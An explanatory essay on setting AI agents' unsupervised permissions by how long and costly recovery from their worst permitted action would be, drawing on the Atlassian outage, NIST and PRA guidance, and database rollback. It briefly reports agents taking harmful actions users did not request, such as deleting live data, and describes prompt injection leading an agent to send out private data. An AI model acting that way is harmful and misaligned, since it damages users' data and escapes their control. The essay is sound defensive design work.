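# Time to recover as the yardstick for what AI agents may do unsupervised

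## Agents, their permissions and the question of what to leave unsupervised

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools, which are programs that read or change things outside the model. An agent can issue a refund, email the customer and correct the accounts hundreds of times a day, whereas a chatbot without tools can only draft a letter about the refund. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, manage files and, increasingly, move money. Someone has to decide which of these actions may take effect before a person approves them.

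The decision about what to leave unsupervised can be based on how likely the agent is to do something harmful, or on how long recovery would take and how much it would cost if the agent did the worst thing its permissions allow. The choice between them depends on what happens when an agent acts and where a person can step in or a rule can apply.

### From a request to an effect

The model at the centre of an agent produces text and never runs anything on its own, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers who build on the company's Claude models. Another program has to carry out any action the model specifies.

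A shop might use an agent to handle refunds. Its developers write an application that sends the model the customer's complaint, along with a description of each available tool and the details it needs. One tool issues refunds and needs an order number and an amount. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names the refund tool and fills in the order number and £40. The tool call does not itself move any money. The application then contacts the payment company, presents a credential and asks for the transfer. The payment company checks the credential, pays out £40 and reports success. The application passes the report to the model, which then makes another tool call, perhaps to email the customer, or finishes with an answer.

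A credential is a password, key or token that proves to another system that whoever presents it has the right to act. The payment company sees only a valid key, not the complaint or the model's reasons. If the same key also authorises payments to new bank accounts, the agent may be able to make those too, even if its developers didn't intend it to. In an example from Stein (2026), *How are AI agents used?*, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, gives login details to a browser tool, or gives access tokens to a tool that runs code. An agent's permission scope is the set of actions that its credentials and rules let it carry out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for much the same thing, counting the tools, permissions and systems within reach.

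When an application runs an agent's tool calls itself, it can check each request before executing it. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of those calls only once they are complete. A developer who plans to review calls beforehand needs to know where they run.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Once a developer wraps a service in a small program called an MCP server, any agent that supports the standard can use that service.

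### The usual limits

The simplest limit is read-only access, which lets the agent look at files or records but not change them. OpenAI's *Permissions*, part of the manual for the company's coding agent Codex, describes a read-only profile and a wider one that allows edits only in selected folders. Read-only access protects data from damage, but it protects less against disclosure. The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or a calendar invitation, and a model that follows it sends the private data out. Each tool involved may look harmless. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) conclude that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use in the same session.

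An allow-list names what an agent may use or reach. OpenAI applies one to the network connections of its own Codex agents. Connections to expected destinations go through, connections to unwanted ones fail, and an unfamiliar domain needs approval. When such rules conflict, their order matters. Docker, a software company whose agent product has similar settings, checks prohibitions before permissions.

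Spending caps limit the money an agent can commit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists a budget among the controls for an agent that delegates work to people or to other agents. A limit of £50 per refund does little if the agent can issue a thousand refunds, but a limit of £500 per day holds whatever the agent does, provided the payment system enforces it.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running the agent's commands. The operating system enforces the boundary, so the limit does not depend on the model's judgement. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's own computer can typically touch only the current project, with network access off by default. Users can loosen these limits, and the loosest setting, which OpenAI labels dangerous, removes the file and network boundaries. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes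 that tight sandboxes take work to maintain because each new capability needs its own configuration.

An approval prompt pauses the agent and asks a person to allow or refuse a particular tool call. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long showed these prompts by default before running commands or changing files, and users approved 97% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start with an automated check instead. A classifier examines each tool call and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

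Applications that still prompt users for approval need a way to tell which tool calls warrant it, and MCP provides labels for this. A tool's maker can mark it as read-only or destructive, and the standard treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. Because the labels aren't enforced, a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and use it to delete files. The maintainers therefore advise developers to rely on sandboxes and network controls for actual guarantees.

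Read-only access, allow-lists, caps and sandboxes all shrink an agent's permission scope. An approval prompt leaves the scope unchanged but requires a person to approve some of the actions within it. This works only if the prompt comes before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that when an agent asks after committing an irreversible action, the person is only being notified and has no control over it.

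### How much agents do unsupervised

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied what limits agents work under and how risky their actions are. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the service through which other firms build products on Claude. Claude read each call in context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and judged whether the agent had safeguards, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could reverse the action.

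By this count, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in a sample of this size. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

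Claude also scored each call for risk and for autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic treats these scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements.

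The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates can also miss some involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot observe.

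The 0.8% deserves more caution, because a model that classifies tool calls has only the requests and their context, and whether an action can be reversed depends largely on other things. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample were real or simulated. A request to delete a table doesn't normally show whether a working backup exists or how soon anyone would notice the loss, and these differences can make the same deletion a nuisance at one company and a permanent loss at another.

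Anthropic examined each call in isolation and could not reconstruct longer sequences, so it could miss harm caused by a combination of calls. For example, an agent that deletes a file and its backup destroys the data, but each deletion looks reversible if the other copy is assumed to exist. Counting by call also gives most weight to agents that make many small calls, and software engineering accounts for nearly half the sample. If each of an agent's tasks consists of making 199 edits to a document and then emailing it to a client, only 0.5% of the agent's calls are irreversible, but every task includes an irreversible action.

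Using Claude to grade the actions of agents that run on Claude is also a difficulty, because a model that mistakes an irreversible action for a reversible one while working may make the same mistake while grading. Anthropic validated the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy constraints kept its researchers from inspecting customers' data by hand.

More recent publications cover related quantities but do not re-estimate the 0.8%. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and used download counts for a subset of them as a proxy for use. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them do medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast. A downloaded tool may never be called, so the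 figures describe what developers are equipping agents to do. Stein does, however, cite agents in production that have deleted live databases.

Anthropic's August announcement also reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. It gives separate figures for sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Of those with the automated check, 2.4% did. Because these sessions had already been flagged as suspicious, the percentages don't measure how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

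### Two rules for deciding

The first rule, the likelihood rule, sets an agent's permissions by p(a), the chance that the agent takes a given harmful action a, measured per action or per period. The organisation leaves action a unsupervised when p(a) is at or below a limit P that it has chosen. An agent that makes fewer mistakes therefore gets broader permissions.

Much of the existing work on agents supplies the kind of evidence this rule needs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, describes scales of autonomy that run from systems limited to a single automated task to those that perform every task without oversight. It finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs. Benchmark results are relevant to how often an agent will fail but provide little information about the consequences of a failure.

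The second rule, the recovery rule, scopes permissions by recovery cost. The recovery cost C(a) of an action or sequence of actions a includes the time from the harmful action to a verified acceptable state, the money and labour spent on getting there, and any permanent loss. The rule leaves the whole permission scope unsupervised only if the highest C(a) in that scope is within a limit K. It does not use the likelihood p(a). If the scope fails the test, the organisation can remove the action that exceeds K or require a person's approval for it.

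*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether an action needs approval from whether it can be reversed. A manager's approval of an email, for example, does not make it retrievable once sent. In the paper's account, requiring a person to authorise an action is a choice about the system's design, while reversibility is a property of the action and depends on what the tool does and how difficult or expensive it is to undo in practice.

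Current guidance tends to consider both reliability and reversibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, set according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. These criteria can conflict, for example when a reliable agent takes an action that is hard to reverse.

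An office agent might have two duties, filing invoices and sending routine emails. It files the invoices in a shared folder that keeps every earlier version, and it misfiles one in 20. An automatic check flags each error at once, and a clerk corrects it in five minutes. One in 100,000 of the agent's emails goes to an outsider with the staff payroll file attached. The outsider reads the file, and no later step can undo the disclosure.

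Suppose the office sets P at one error in 1,000 actions and K at an hour's work with no lasting loss. Under the likelihood rule, a person must approve the filing, which goes wrong at fifty times the allowed rate, while the emails can go out unsupervised. Under the recovery rule, the agent may file unsupervised, but either a person must approve the emails or the agent must lose access to the payroll file.

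Both answers have drawbacks. With 200 invoices a day, the clerk would spend 50 minutes daily correcting unsupervised filing. With 50 emails a day, the payroll leak would happen on average once in about five and a half years, and preventing it through approvals would require a person to read some 100,000 messages for each leak. The rules agree only when errors are rare and easy to repair, or frequent and permanent. The office can estimate the likelihood of errors from the agent's record, but the difficulty of recovery depends on the office's backups, the people who receive a message, and how quickly somebody notices a problem.

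## What time to recover measures

Time to recover runs from a harmful action to a verified acceptable state. It is the sum of four parts:

T = t(notice) + t(decide) + t(restore) + t(verify)

Noticing lasts until a person or an automatic check detects that something is wrong. Deciding means finding the cause, working out what the action affected and choosing a repair. Restoring means carrying out the repair, and verifying means checking that it worked and broke nothing else.

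Suppose an agent that tidies a customer database merges the records of two people called J. Smith at nine on a Monday morning. One of them complains at ten on Tuesday, 25 hours later. An administrator spends two hours finding the merge and deciding how to undo it, one hour separating the records, and three hours checking them against old invoices. The time to recover is 31 hours, although a company that timed only the repair would record one hour.

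NIST, the US standards institute, suggested timing security incidents in much the same way in its 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*. The guide suggests measuring the time from the start of an incident to its discovery, to the first assessment of its impact, and to later stages such as containment and recovery. It counts labour separately, because a one-hour repair may need one person or fifty.

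### What a duration leaves out

Two companies might each restore a deleted database in an hour, one from a backup made five minutes before the deletion and the other from the previous night's backup. Their times to recover are equal, but the second company has lost most of a day's orders. The residue, which is whatever stays lost or changed after recovery, has to appear next to the duration.

Residue also makes it harder to decide what counts as "acceptable". When the office agent in the earlier example emails the payroll file to an outsider, the office might find the email, warn its staff and close the matter within an hour. If the office accepts that outcome, the time to recover is an hour and the residue is the outsider's knowledge of everyone's salary. If it doesn't, no acceptable state exists and the time to recover is infinite. An organisation can make almost any recovery look quick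 by lowering its standard after an incident, so it needs to set the standard beforehand.

Time, money and residue can be combined into a single recovery cost only if someone puts a price on an hour's delay or a lost record. The limit K can instead be a separate maximum for each, such as four hours, £500 and no lost customer data, and an action that exceeds any of them fails. Time to recover also doesn't measure how much harm people suffer in the meantime. Losing a hospital's drug records for an hour counts the same as losing its canteen menu for an hour.

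### The Atlassian outage

Atlassian, the company that makes the project tracker Jira, had an outage that began on 5 April 2022 (Atlassian, 2022). People caused it, but an AI agent with the same permissions could have done the same thing. Atlassian wanted to remove an outdated app from its customers' sites. One team gave another the identifiers of entire sites instead of those of the app, and the deletion tool accepted both kinds without a warning. The script had passed peer review and had run correctly on 30 sites with the right identifiers. On its next run, with the wrong ones, it deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

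The timestamps in the review allow a rough split of the duration:

| Part | What happened (times in UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Deletions began at 07:38. A customer filed the first support ticket at 07:46, and Atlassian confirmed an incident at 08:17. | 8 to 39 minutes |
| Deciding | Staff traced the deletions to the script at 08:53. They proposed the method that restored most sites on 9 April. | 36 minutes to find the cause, 4 days to propose the main method |
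| Restoring and verifying | The first customers had their sites back on 8 April and the last by 18 April. | About 3 to 13 days |

Atlassian took 75 minutes from the first deletion to find the cause, about 0.4% of the time the last customers waited for service to be restored. A customer raised the alarm. Atlassian's monitoring detected nothing because the deletions had gone through a standard procedure.

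Atlassian's engineers were still deciding how to restore the sites after they had begun restoring them. They first built a new site for each deleted one, which took about 70 steps and some 48 hours per batch. The new sites had new identifiers, so engineers had to update large numbers of records in other systems. At that pace the work would have taken three weeks. The second method reused the old identifiers, removed over half the steps and took about 12 hours per site. Atlassian used it for 771 of the 883 sites between 14 and 17 April. The sum therefore works best when calculated for each site separately, with the slowest site's time taken as the total.

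Verifying is hard to separate from restoring because both methods ended with checks, the last of them by customers, but the checks were a large part of the work. Atlassian had more than 450 support engineers test restored sites in shifts around the clock, and this testing became a bottleneck once data restoration became faster.

Atlassian had backups throughout and regularly used them to restore single customers or small groups, but it had no automated way to restore hundreds of sites at once. The databases also held the data of other customers, more than 99.6% of whom were still working normally, so engineers couldn't return a whole database to its earlier state. They had to extract the deleted customers' data piece by piece. The script had also deleted contact details that Atlassian needed to reach the affected customers, and rebuilding the contact list took days. Most of those customers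 couldn't submit a support ticket in the usual way without a valid site address.

The remaining damage was small by comparison. Atlassian says customers lost at most the last five minutes of data before each deletion. For 57 customers, however, it had restored some databases to an earlier point than intended, which it discovered only in an audit after their sites were back. When it published the review, it had recovered the missing data but was still helping these customers apply it. Atlassian counted their sites as restored, but by the definition used here they had not yet fully recovered. The recovery effort involved hundreds of engineers and support staff, and a freeze on other code changes across the engineering department.

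### Why the figure needs drills

Customers in a single outage waited from three days to nearly two weeks for recovery, whereas restoring one deleted site would have been routine. Time to recover is therefore a distribution, and it depends on the scale of the mistake, the time of day, who is on duty and whether the backup works.

Suppose a team practises restoring a deleted database 20 times. In 18 of the runs it takes about 40 minutes. In another it takes five hours because the only person with the password is on a flight, and in the last the database can't be restored because the backup is corrupt. The typical time is 40 minutes, but an organisation that wants a limit it can rely on should look at the slowest runs. Five hours covers 95% of the runs, but no time limit would cover 99% because one run never succeeds.

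Even after 20 successful restorations in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The recovery rule has to account for the likelihood that recovery fails, even though it leaves out the likelihood that an agent takes a harmful action.

Drills are not much use unless they resemble the worst case. Atlassian had often simulated incidents before its outage, but they were smaller and involved fewer people. Afterward it promised regular exercises in restoring all its products for large sets of sites. A drill that everyone expects also doesn't measure how long people take to notice a problem.

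A delay in noticing an error also lengthens the other parts of the time to recover, because people keep working with the wrong data. An agent might list an £80 coat at £8 in a shop that then takes ten orders an hour at that price. If a clerk needs six minutes to correct each order, every hour before somebody notices adds an hour of repair, so the time to recover grows by two hours. Once the coats have shipped, the clerk also depends on customers to return them, and some won't.

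Time to recover grows suddenly when an undo window closes. Atlassian keeps its backups for 30 days, and many of the deleted sites had few or no active users. If the script had deleted only those sites, and nobody had looked at them for five weeks, the backups needed to restore them would have expired. Atlassian's main remedy was a new undo window. It committed to "soft deletes", which keep data recoverable for a set period before erasing it, and in November 2022 it announced a delay on deleting whole sites.

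### Recovery objectives and other uses of the word

Disaster planners already use several similar measures. A recovery time objective (RTO) is a target for how quickly a service or its data should be back. A recovery point objective (RPO) is a target for how much recent data a recovery may lose, expressed as a length of time. Atlassian met its one-hour RPO but missed its RTO. An organisation can set a four-hour RTO and still take two weeks to recover, so a target can't replace a measured time to recover. The RPO covers lost data but not other kinds of residue, such as a leaked file.

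Mean time to recovery is an average over past incidents. A company that has had 99 outages of ten minutes and one of two weeks has a mean of about three and a half hours, though none of its outages lasted close to that long. The average also covers only past incidents, and the worst action an agent's permissions allow may never have happened. Maximum tolerable downtime is the longest interruption an organisation can bear, so it corresponds to K, the limit that recovery times are compared with.

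These measures were designed mainly for services that stop working, but an agent can do damage without stopping anything. The database with the merged J. Smith records ran normally for all 31 hours, so its measured downtime would have been zero.

Research on AI agents often uses "recovery" in an unrelated sense, to mean that an agent carries on with its task after a tool fails. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) examines whether an agent's next move after a failed tool call is to retry, fix the call or stop. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studies how agents correct their own errors and finds that the median recovery takes two steps. The benchmark *When Tools Fail* (2026) has a measure called "Recovery Cost", which penalises tool calls beyond the minimum needed to finish the task after a disturbance. It runs from zero, for an agent that wastes no calls, to one, for an agent that fails to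 recover. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) defines the recovery rate as the share of whole tasks that end in success.

None of these figures measures the repair of harm. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a system that finds a replacement for a failed tool in under a millisecond. In one test case, the email service goes down after the agent has issued a refund, and the system finds another way to send the confirmation. If the refund had gone to the wrong person, the agent would still have finished the task without recovering the money. Retrying can also add to the harm, for example when an agent repeats a successful payment because the confirmation got lost.

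### NIST's four categories

An organisation that can't estimate a distribution may still be able to sort actions into broad classes. The 2012 guide from NIST defines four, based on recovery effort. An incident is "regular" if the time to recovery is predictable with existing resources, and "supplemented" if it is predictable with additional ones. It is "extended" if the time is unpredictable and the organisation needs more resources and outside help. It is "not recoverable" if recovery is impossible, as when someone has stolen sensitive data and posted it publicly.

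The categories depend on predictability more than on length. A repair that reliably takes existing staff a week is regular, while one that might take two hours or two months is extended. For Atlassian, restoring a single site was regular, but restoring 883 was extended, at least during the first week. During that week, the company could not say when customers would have their sites back, and its first method required help from the makers of outside apps. The same deletion tool could cause incidents in either category, depending on how many identifiers somebody gave it.

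NIST intended the categories to help teams decide which incident to handle first. An incident that causes major disruption but is easy to fix deserves immediate attention, whereas if recovery is impossible, the team's effort is better spent on preventing a repeat. Anyone who uses the categories to set an agent's permissions has to apply them in advance, to incidents they can only imagine or rehearse.

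The guide is also no longer in force. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced it with Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a complete rewrite that omits the four categories. Recoverability remains only as one example in a list of factors for ranking incidents, which also includes the importance of the affected system. They give no specific reason for dropping the categories. They leave out much of the old practical detail, partly because it changes too quickly for a fixed document.

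Revision 3 supports a broad definition of recovery. Nelson and colleagues write that in 2012 organisations usually completed response and recovery within a day or two, and that recovery now often takes weeks or months. They advise staff to check backups before using them and to verify restored systems before putting them back online. Recovery ends when it meets the criteria for declaring it over, so an organisation that measures only until its data is restored underestimates its time to recover.

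### Limits that ignore probability

British banks and insurers already have to set limits on disruption regardless of how likely it is. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, explains what it expects of them in *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021; current text March 2022). A separate statement on incident reporting, SS1/26, takes effect in March 2027.

Each firm must identify its important business services, meaning those whose disruption could threaten the firm, insurance policyholders or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. It sets an impact tolerance for each service, which is the maximum disruption the firm can tolerate. The tolerance must include a length of time or a deadline, such as 24 hours or the end of the day. Firms can add other measures, such as the number or value of interrupted transactions.

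A firm can find the limit by imagining that a service is down for a certain period and asking whether the outage would put the firm at risk. If not, it imagines longer outages until one would. In an example from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a company that holds securities for asset managers judges that six hours of disruption could harm its customers and that eight hours could threaten the company itself.

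When setting an impact tolerance, firms have to assume that the disruption will happen and "should not consider the cause or probability of disruption". An impact tolerance is similar to K in that it describes how much a firm can withstand, whatever goes wrong. But it applies to services and doesn't specify which actions a firm should permit. To use it for an agent, a bank would have to work out which services each of the agent's permissions could disrupt, and for how long.

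The regulator also counts a service as outside its tolerance if it keeps running on unreliable data, a failure that measures of downtime alone leave out. Firms must test their recovery plans for corrupted data as well as for outages. Suspending a service may do less harm than continuing to run it on unreliable data.

Firms have to consider probability again when they test whether they can stay within their limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority's binding rules require this only for "severe but plausible" disruptions, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply. Somebody therefore has to make a rough judgement about which scenarios are too unlikely to count. An organisation that sets an agent's permissions by the worst action they allow must likewise decide how unlikely a sequence of actions to consider.

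Meeting the limits has also proved difficult. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces parallel rules to protect consumers and markets. In its review *Operational resilience* (2026), the FCA reported good progress a year after the deadline but acknowledged that many firms would struggle to stay within their tolerances in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyberattack or a major failure at an outside supplier.

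An impact tolerance limits the effect of a single disruption, but not how often small disruptions recur. The recovery rule has the same gap if K applies to each mistake separately. Each of the misfiled invoices described earlier takes well under an hour to correct, so a one-hour limit would allow them however many the clerk has to correct in a day.

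## Rollback: returning a system to an earlier state

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state that the system or its operators recorded. The software puts the old state back, so nobody has to design a repair, and the restoration step of recovery can take only seconds. Databases offer the most exact form of rollback, but only for a short time.

### Before and after the commit

A transaction is a group of changes to a database that must take effect together or not at all. *Transactions*, a chapter in the manual for the PostgreSQL database, uses the example of a $100 payment from Alice to Bob. The database has to subtract $100 from Alice's balance and add it to Bob's, and a crash between the two steps must not make the money disappear.

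Suppose Alice has $500 and Bob has $200. SQLite, a small database that runs inside other applications, would carry out the transfer like this in its rollback mode:

1. It locks the database so that no other program can start writing to it.
2. It copies the original contents of the parts it is about to change, with the balances of 500 and 200, into a separate file called the rollback journal. It waits until the journal is safely on disk.
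3. It locks out readers too, and writes the new balances of 400 and 300 into the database.
4. Once those are on disk, it deletes the journal. This deletion is the commit, the instant at which the transfer becomes final.

If the power fails during step 3, the journal is still there. The next program to open the database finds it and copies the old contents back, as if the transfer had never begun. If the power fails after step 4, there is no journal and the transfer stands. An application can also use the ROLLBACK command to cancel a transaction before the commit, for instance because Alice's balance has gone below zero.

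At this stage the database can undo the transfer exactly, because it holds the complete old values and nobody else has acted on the new ones. The locks ensure the second condition. Without them, another transaction could read Bob's balance of $300 too early and let him withdraw all of it. Cancelling the transfer would then also mean cancelling the withdrawal, which might already be final.

After the commit, SQLite has discarded its record of the old balances, and other programs can read the new ones. Bob can now withdraw the money from a cash machine. A ROLLBACK command can no longer undo the transfer because no transaction is open. The bank needs a second transaction to move the money back, which works only if Bob still has it.

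An agent often can't roll back a change because its tool commits the change before the agent sees any result. PostgreSQL commits each command immediately unless the application has explicitly opened a longer transaction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a tool that lets agents update an SQLite database. The tool committed each update before replying, so a ROLLBACK sent afterwards had nothing to cancel. With such a tool, an agent that spots its mistake in the reply can restore the data exactly only if someone saved the old values separately.

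### Actions a system cannot take back

In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981), a database researcher at Tandem Computers, sorted actions by what a system must do about them when a transaction fails. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing. The system can and must undo a protected action, such as changing a database record. A real action cannot be undone once it has happened. Gray's examples of real actions are operating a cash dispenser, moving parts of an aeroplane's wings, and committing the transaction itself.

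Every protected action leaves a log record with the old value and the new one, so the system can undo actions by working backwards through the log. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth and followed back out. Following the string did not revive the Minotaur he had killed, which "was not a protected object", and rollback likewise does not undo changes to unprotected objects.

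Real actions have to wait until the transaction commits. A cash machine, for example, first records the withdrawal and the instruction to pay out, then commits, then dispenses the notes. If the transaction fails before the commit, no money has left the machine. Each instruction also carries a number, so that a machine restarting after a crash can recognise an instruction it has already carried out and doesn't pay twice.

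An action's class depends on the system as well as the action itself. Overwriting a customer's address is a protected action in a database that logs the old address, but the old address is lost on a disk that keeps no copy. A permission to "edit records" may cover both edits that can be undone and edits that can't.

### Holding outputs until rollback is ruled out

The same difficulty arises when many programs exchange messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes programs that regularly save their state as a checkpoint and restart from one after a crash. Suppose a program sends a message and then returns to an earlier checkpoint. The recipient now holds a message that the sender's restored state has no record of sending, so the recipient has to go back too. That can invalidate messages the recipient has sent,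 forcing other programs back as well. In the worst case, this "domino effect" returns every program to the beginning and destroys all their work, even though each had saved checkpoints.

Programs caught in the domino effect lose work, but they can all return to an earlier state. A printer, however, can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover notes it has paid out. Before a system releases an output, it must therefore make sure that it will never need to return to a state from before that output. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem. *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020) points out that a system that goes back and repeats its work may also send the same output again. For example, a payment program restored to a point just before it paid an invoice could pay it a second time.

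Holding outputs causes delay. *Understanding Soft Errors in Uncore Components* (2015), a paper on hardware faults in processors, names two conditions for keeping the delay short: the system must detect errors quickly and must not need to go back far. If a shop wants to be able to undo anything its software did in the past hour, it has to hold each email to a customer for an hour.

Elnozahy and colleagues limit their survey to programs that stop when they fail, which makes the failure easy to notice, but an agent that makes a mistake usually keeps running. To keep the error inside its own systems, the company with the merged J. Smith records would have had to hold every message based on those records for more than a day. Holding the messages might also have delayed the discovery, because the company learned of the error from a customer's complaint.

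### Going back after the commit

An organisation can still roll back after a commit if it keeps the old state somewhere else. Bookkeepers did this for centuries, as Gray notes, by never altering the books and correcting each error with a new entry. Early computer systems also kept old data, because writing a new tape was easier than rewriting the old one. Disks made it convenient to overwrite data, and most designers chose to do so for speed. Backups, snapshots and version control all keep some of the history that overwriting would lose.

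PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes a method that combines a full copy of the database files with a log of every change since. To undo a deletion made at 14:05, an administrator restores the copy and replays the log up to 14:04. The replay can stop at any moment since the copy, but it takes longer if the copy is older. The method doesn't restore the server's configuration files, so an agent that changed those as well would need a second repair. It also restores everything on the database server together, so it can't restore one customer's records alone. Atlassian faced the same constraint when it restored its deleted sites.

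A snapshot records the state of a whole file system at one moment, and returning to it can be very quick. According to Debian's *zfs-rollback* (2025), the manual page for the ZFS rollback command, a rollback discards all data changed since the snapshot. By default, the command goes back only to the latest snapshot. To reach an older one, the user has to destroy every snapshot taken since, so an administrator who guesses too early a date loses the better restore points.

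These methods restore the whole state, which erases any changes other people have made since. Gray suggested recording the change itself instead of the values before and after it. Suppose a shop has 100 coats in stock and an agent records a delivery of 50 that never arrived, which raises the count to 150. The shop then sells 30 coats, which lowers the count to 120. Restoring the old value of 100 would erase the sale from the count, whereas subtracting 50 gives the correct figure of 70. This works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Order does matter for most edits to a document or a settings file, and Gray wrote in 1981 that no one knew how far the technique could be generalised.

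### An email server with an undo command

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a tool meant to undo an operator's mistakes without losing what users had done in the meantime. Brown and Patterson built it around an existing email server at the University of California, Berkeley. A program between the users and the server records each request, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one", before the server handles it. The record includes what the user wanted but not what the server then did to its files, which may have been wrong.

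Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter badly and the server throws away good mail for several hours. Restoring a backup would bring back the old settings but lose all the mail that had arrived since. The tool instead works in three steps:

- Rewind: it returns the server's entire storage, including the operating system, to a point before the mistake.
- Repair: the operator fixes the filter or makes any other change.
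- Replay: the tool sends the recorded requests through the repaired server, which now delivers the lost mail.

Replay can change what users have already seen. If the repaired filter blocks a message that someone has already read, the message vanishes from their inbox. The tool therefore keeps a fingerprint of what each user saw the first time and compares it with the result of the replay. If something is missing or different, the tool usually adds a message to the user's mailbox with an apology and an explanation of the change. If a replayed request refers to a folder that no longer exists, the tool creates a substitute under "Lost&Found". New messages need no explanation, since the purpose was to recover them.

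Wrongly rejected messages were harder to recover, because their senders were outside the system. Brown and Patterson gave the operator an undo window, typically four hours. The sender immediately gets a notice that delivery has failed and that the server will keep trying, but the final rejection is delayed until the window closes. If the operator repairs the server before then, the replay delivers the message. Once the final rejection has gone out, the tool no longer delivers the message, because the sender may have reacted in ways the tool can't detect.

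An explanatory message compensates for an inconsistency that rollback has created. Users still remember what they read, and the message works only if they accept the explanation. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept it, since people already accepted notices from virus filters that had removed a message. They did not try to recall email already sent to other servers.

In tests with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took just under ten minutes on average. The storage system's own restore command took eight seconds, but nobody could undo that restore. Replay ran at 8.8 requests per second, while requests had originally arrived at up to 6.7 per second. At that peak rate, each hour that a mistake goes unnoticed adds about 46 minutes of replay. A single 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of requests, so disk size also limits how far back an operator can go. Brown, Chung and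 colleagues (2004) later tested the tool with human participants and found that it made the service more dependable, though parts of its behaviour needed improvement.

### Testing what an undo command brings back

Agents work on the same files, code and databases as people, and few of those come with a tool like Brown and Patterson's. Waghmare and Sufi tested how well ordinary undo methods perform, as part of a wider scheme for classifying agents' tools by reversibility.

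In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried to remove the agent's edit in three ways. The first wrote back the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved file with the agent's version and the current one, and tried to reverse only the agent's changes. Each combination gave the same result with all four variants of the text:

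| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No restoration; colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | No restoration; colleague's work kept | No restoration; colleague's work kept |

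Restoring the whole file destroyed the colleague's work in all eight cases with a later edit. If a method leaves the file as it is, the colleague's work is preserved, but recovery takes longer because the agent's mistake remains until a person fixes it.

Git, a version control program for software projects, stores a project as a series of saved versions, also called commits. Unlike a database commit, a Git commit keeps the earlier versions. A soft reset undoes the latest commit without changing the files. In the ordinary case, this restored everything the researchers measured. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the reset restored the files and the project's history but not the markers of the unfinished merge. Without those markers, the next commit would no longer join the two lines in the project's history.

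Undoing "the latest commit" was also risky once a colleague had committed after the agent. Going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's commit in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

The database tests had a similar problem. An agent created a table in SQLite, somebody added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table and the row with it. The database then matched its original state, so the recovery would have passed a check against that state. A more careful method saved a row's old value before the agent changed it, and restored that value only if nobody had changed the row since. It undid the agent's change when somebody had edited a different row, and left the data alone when somebody had edited the same row.

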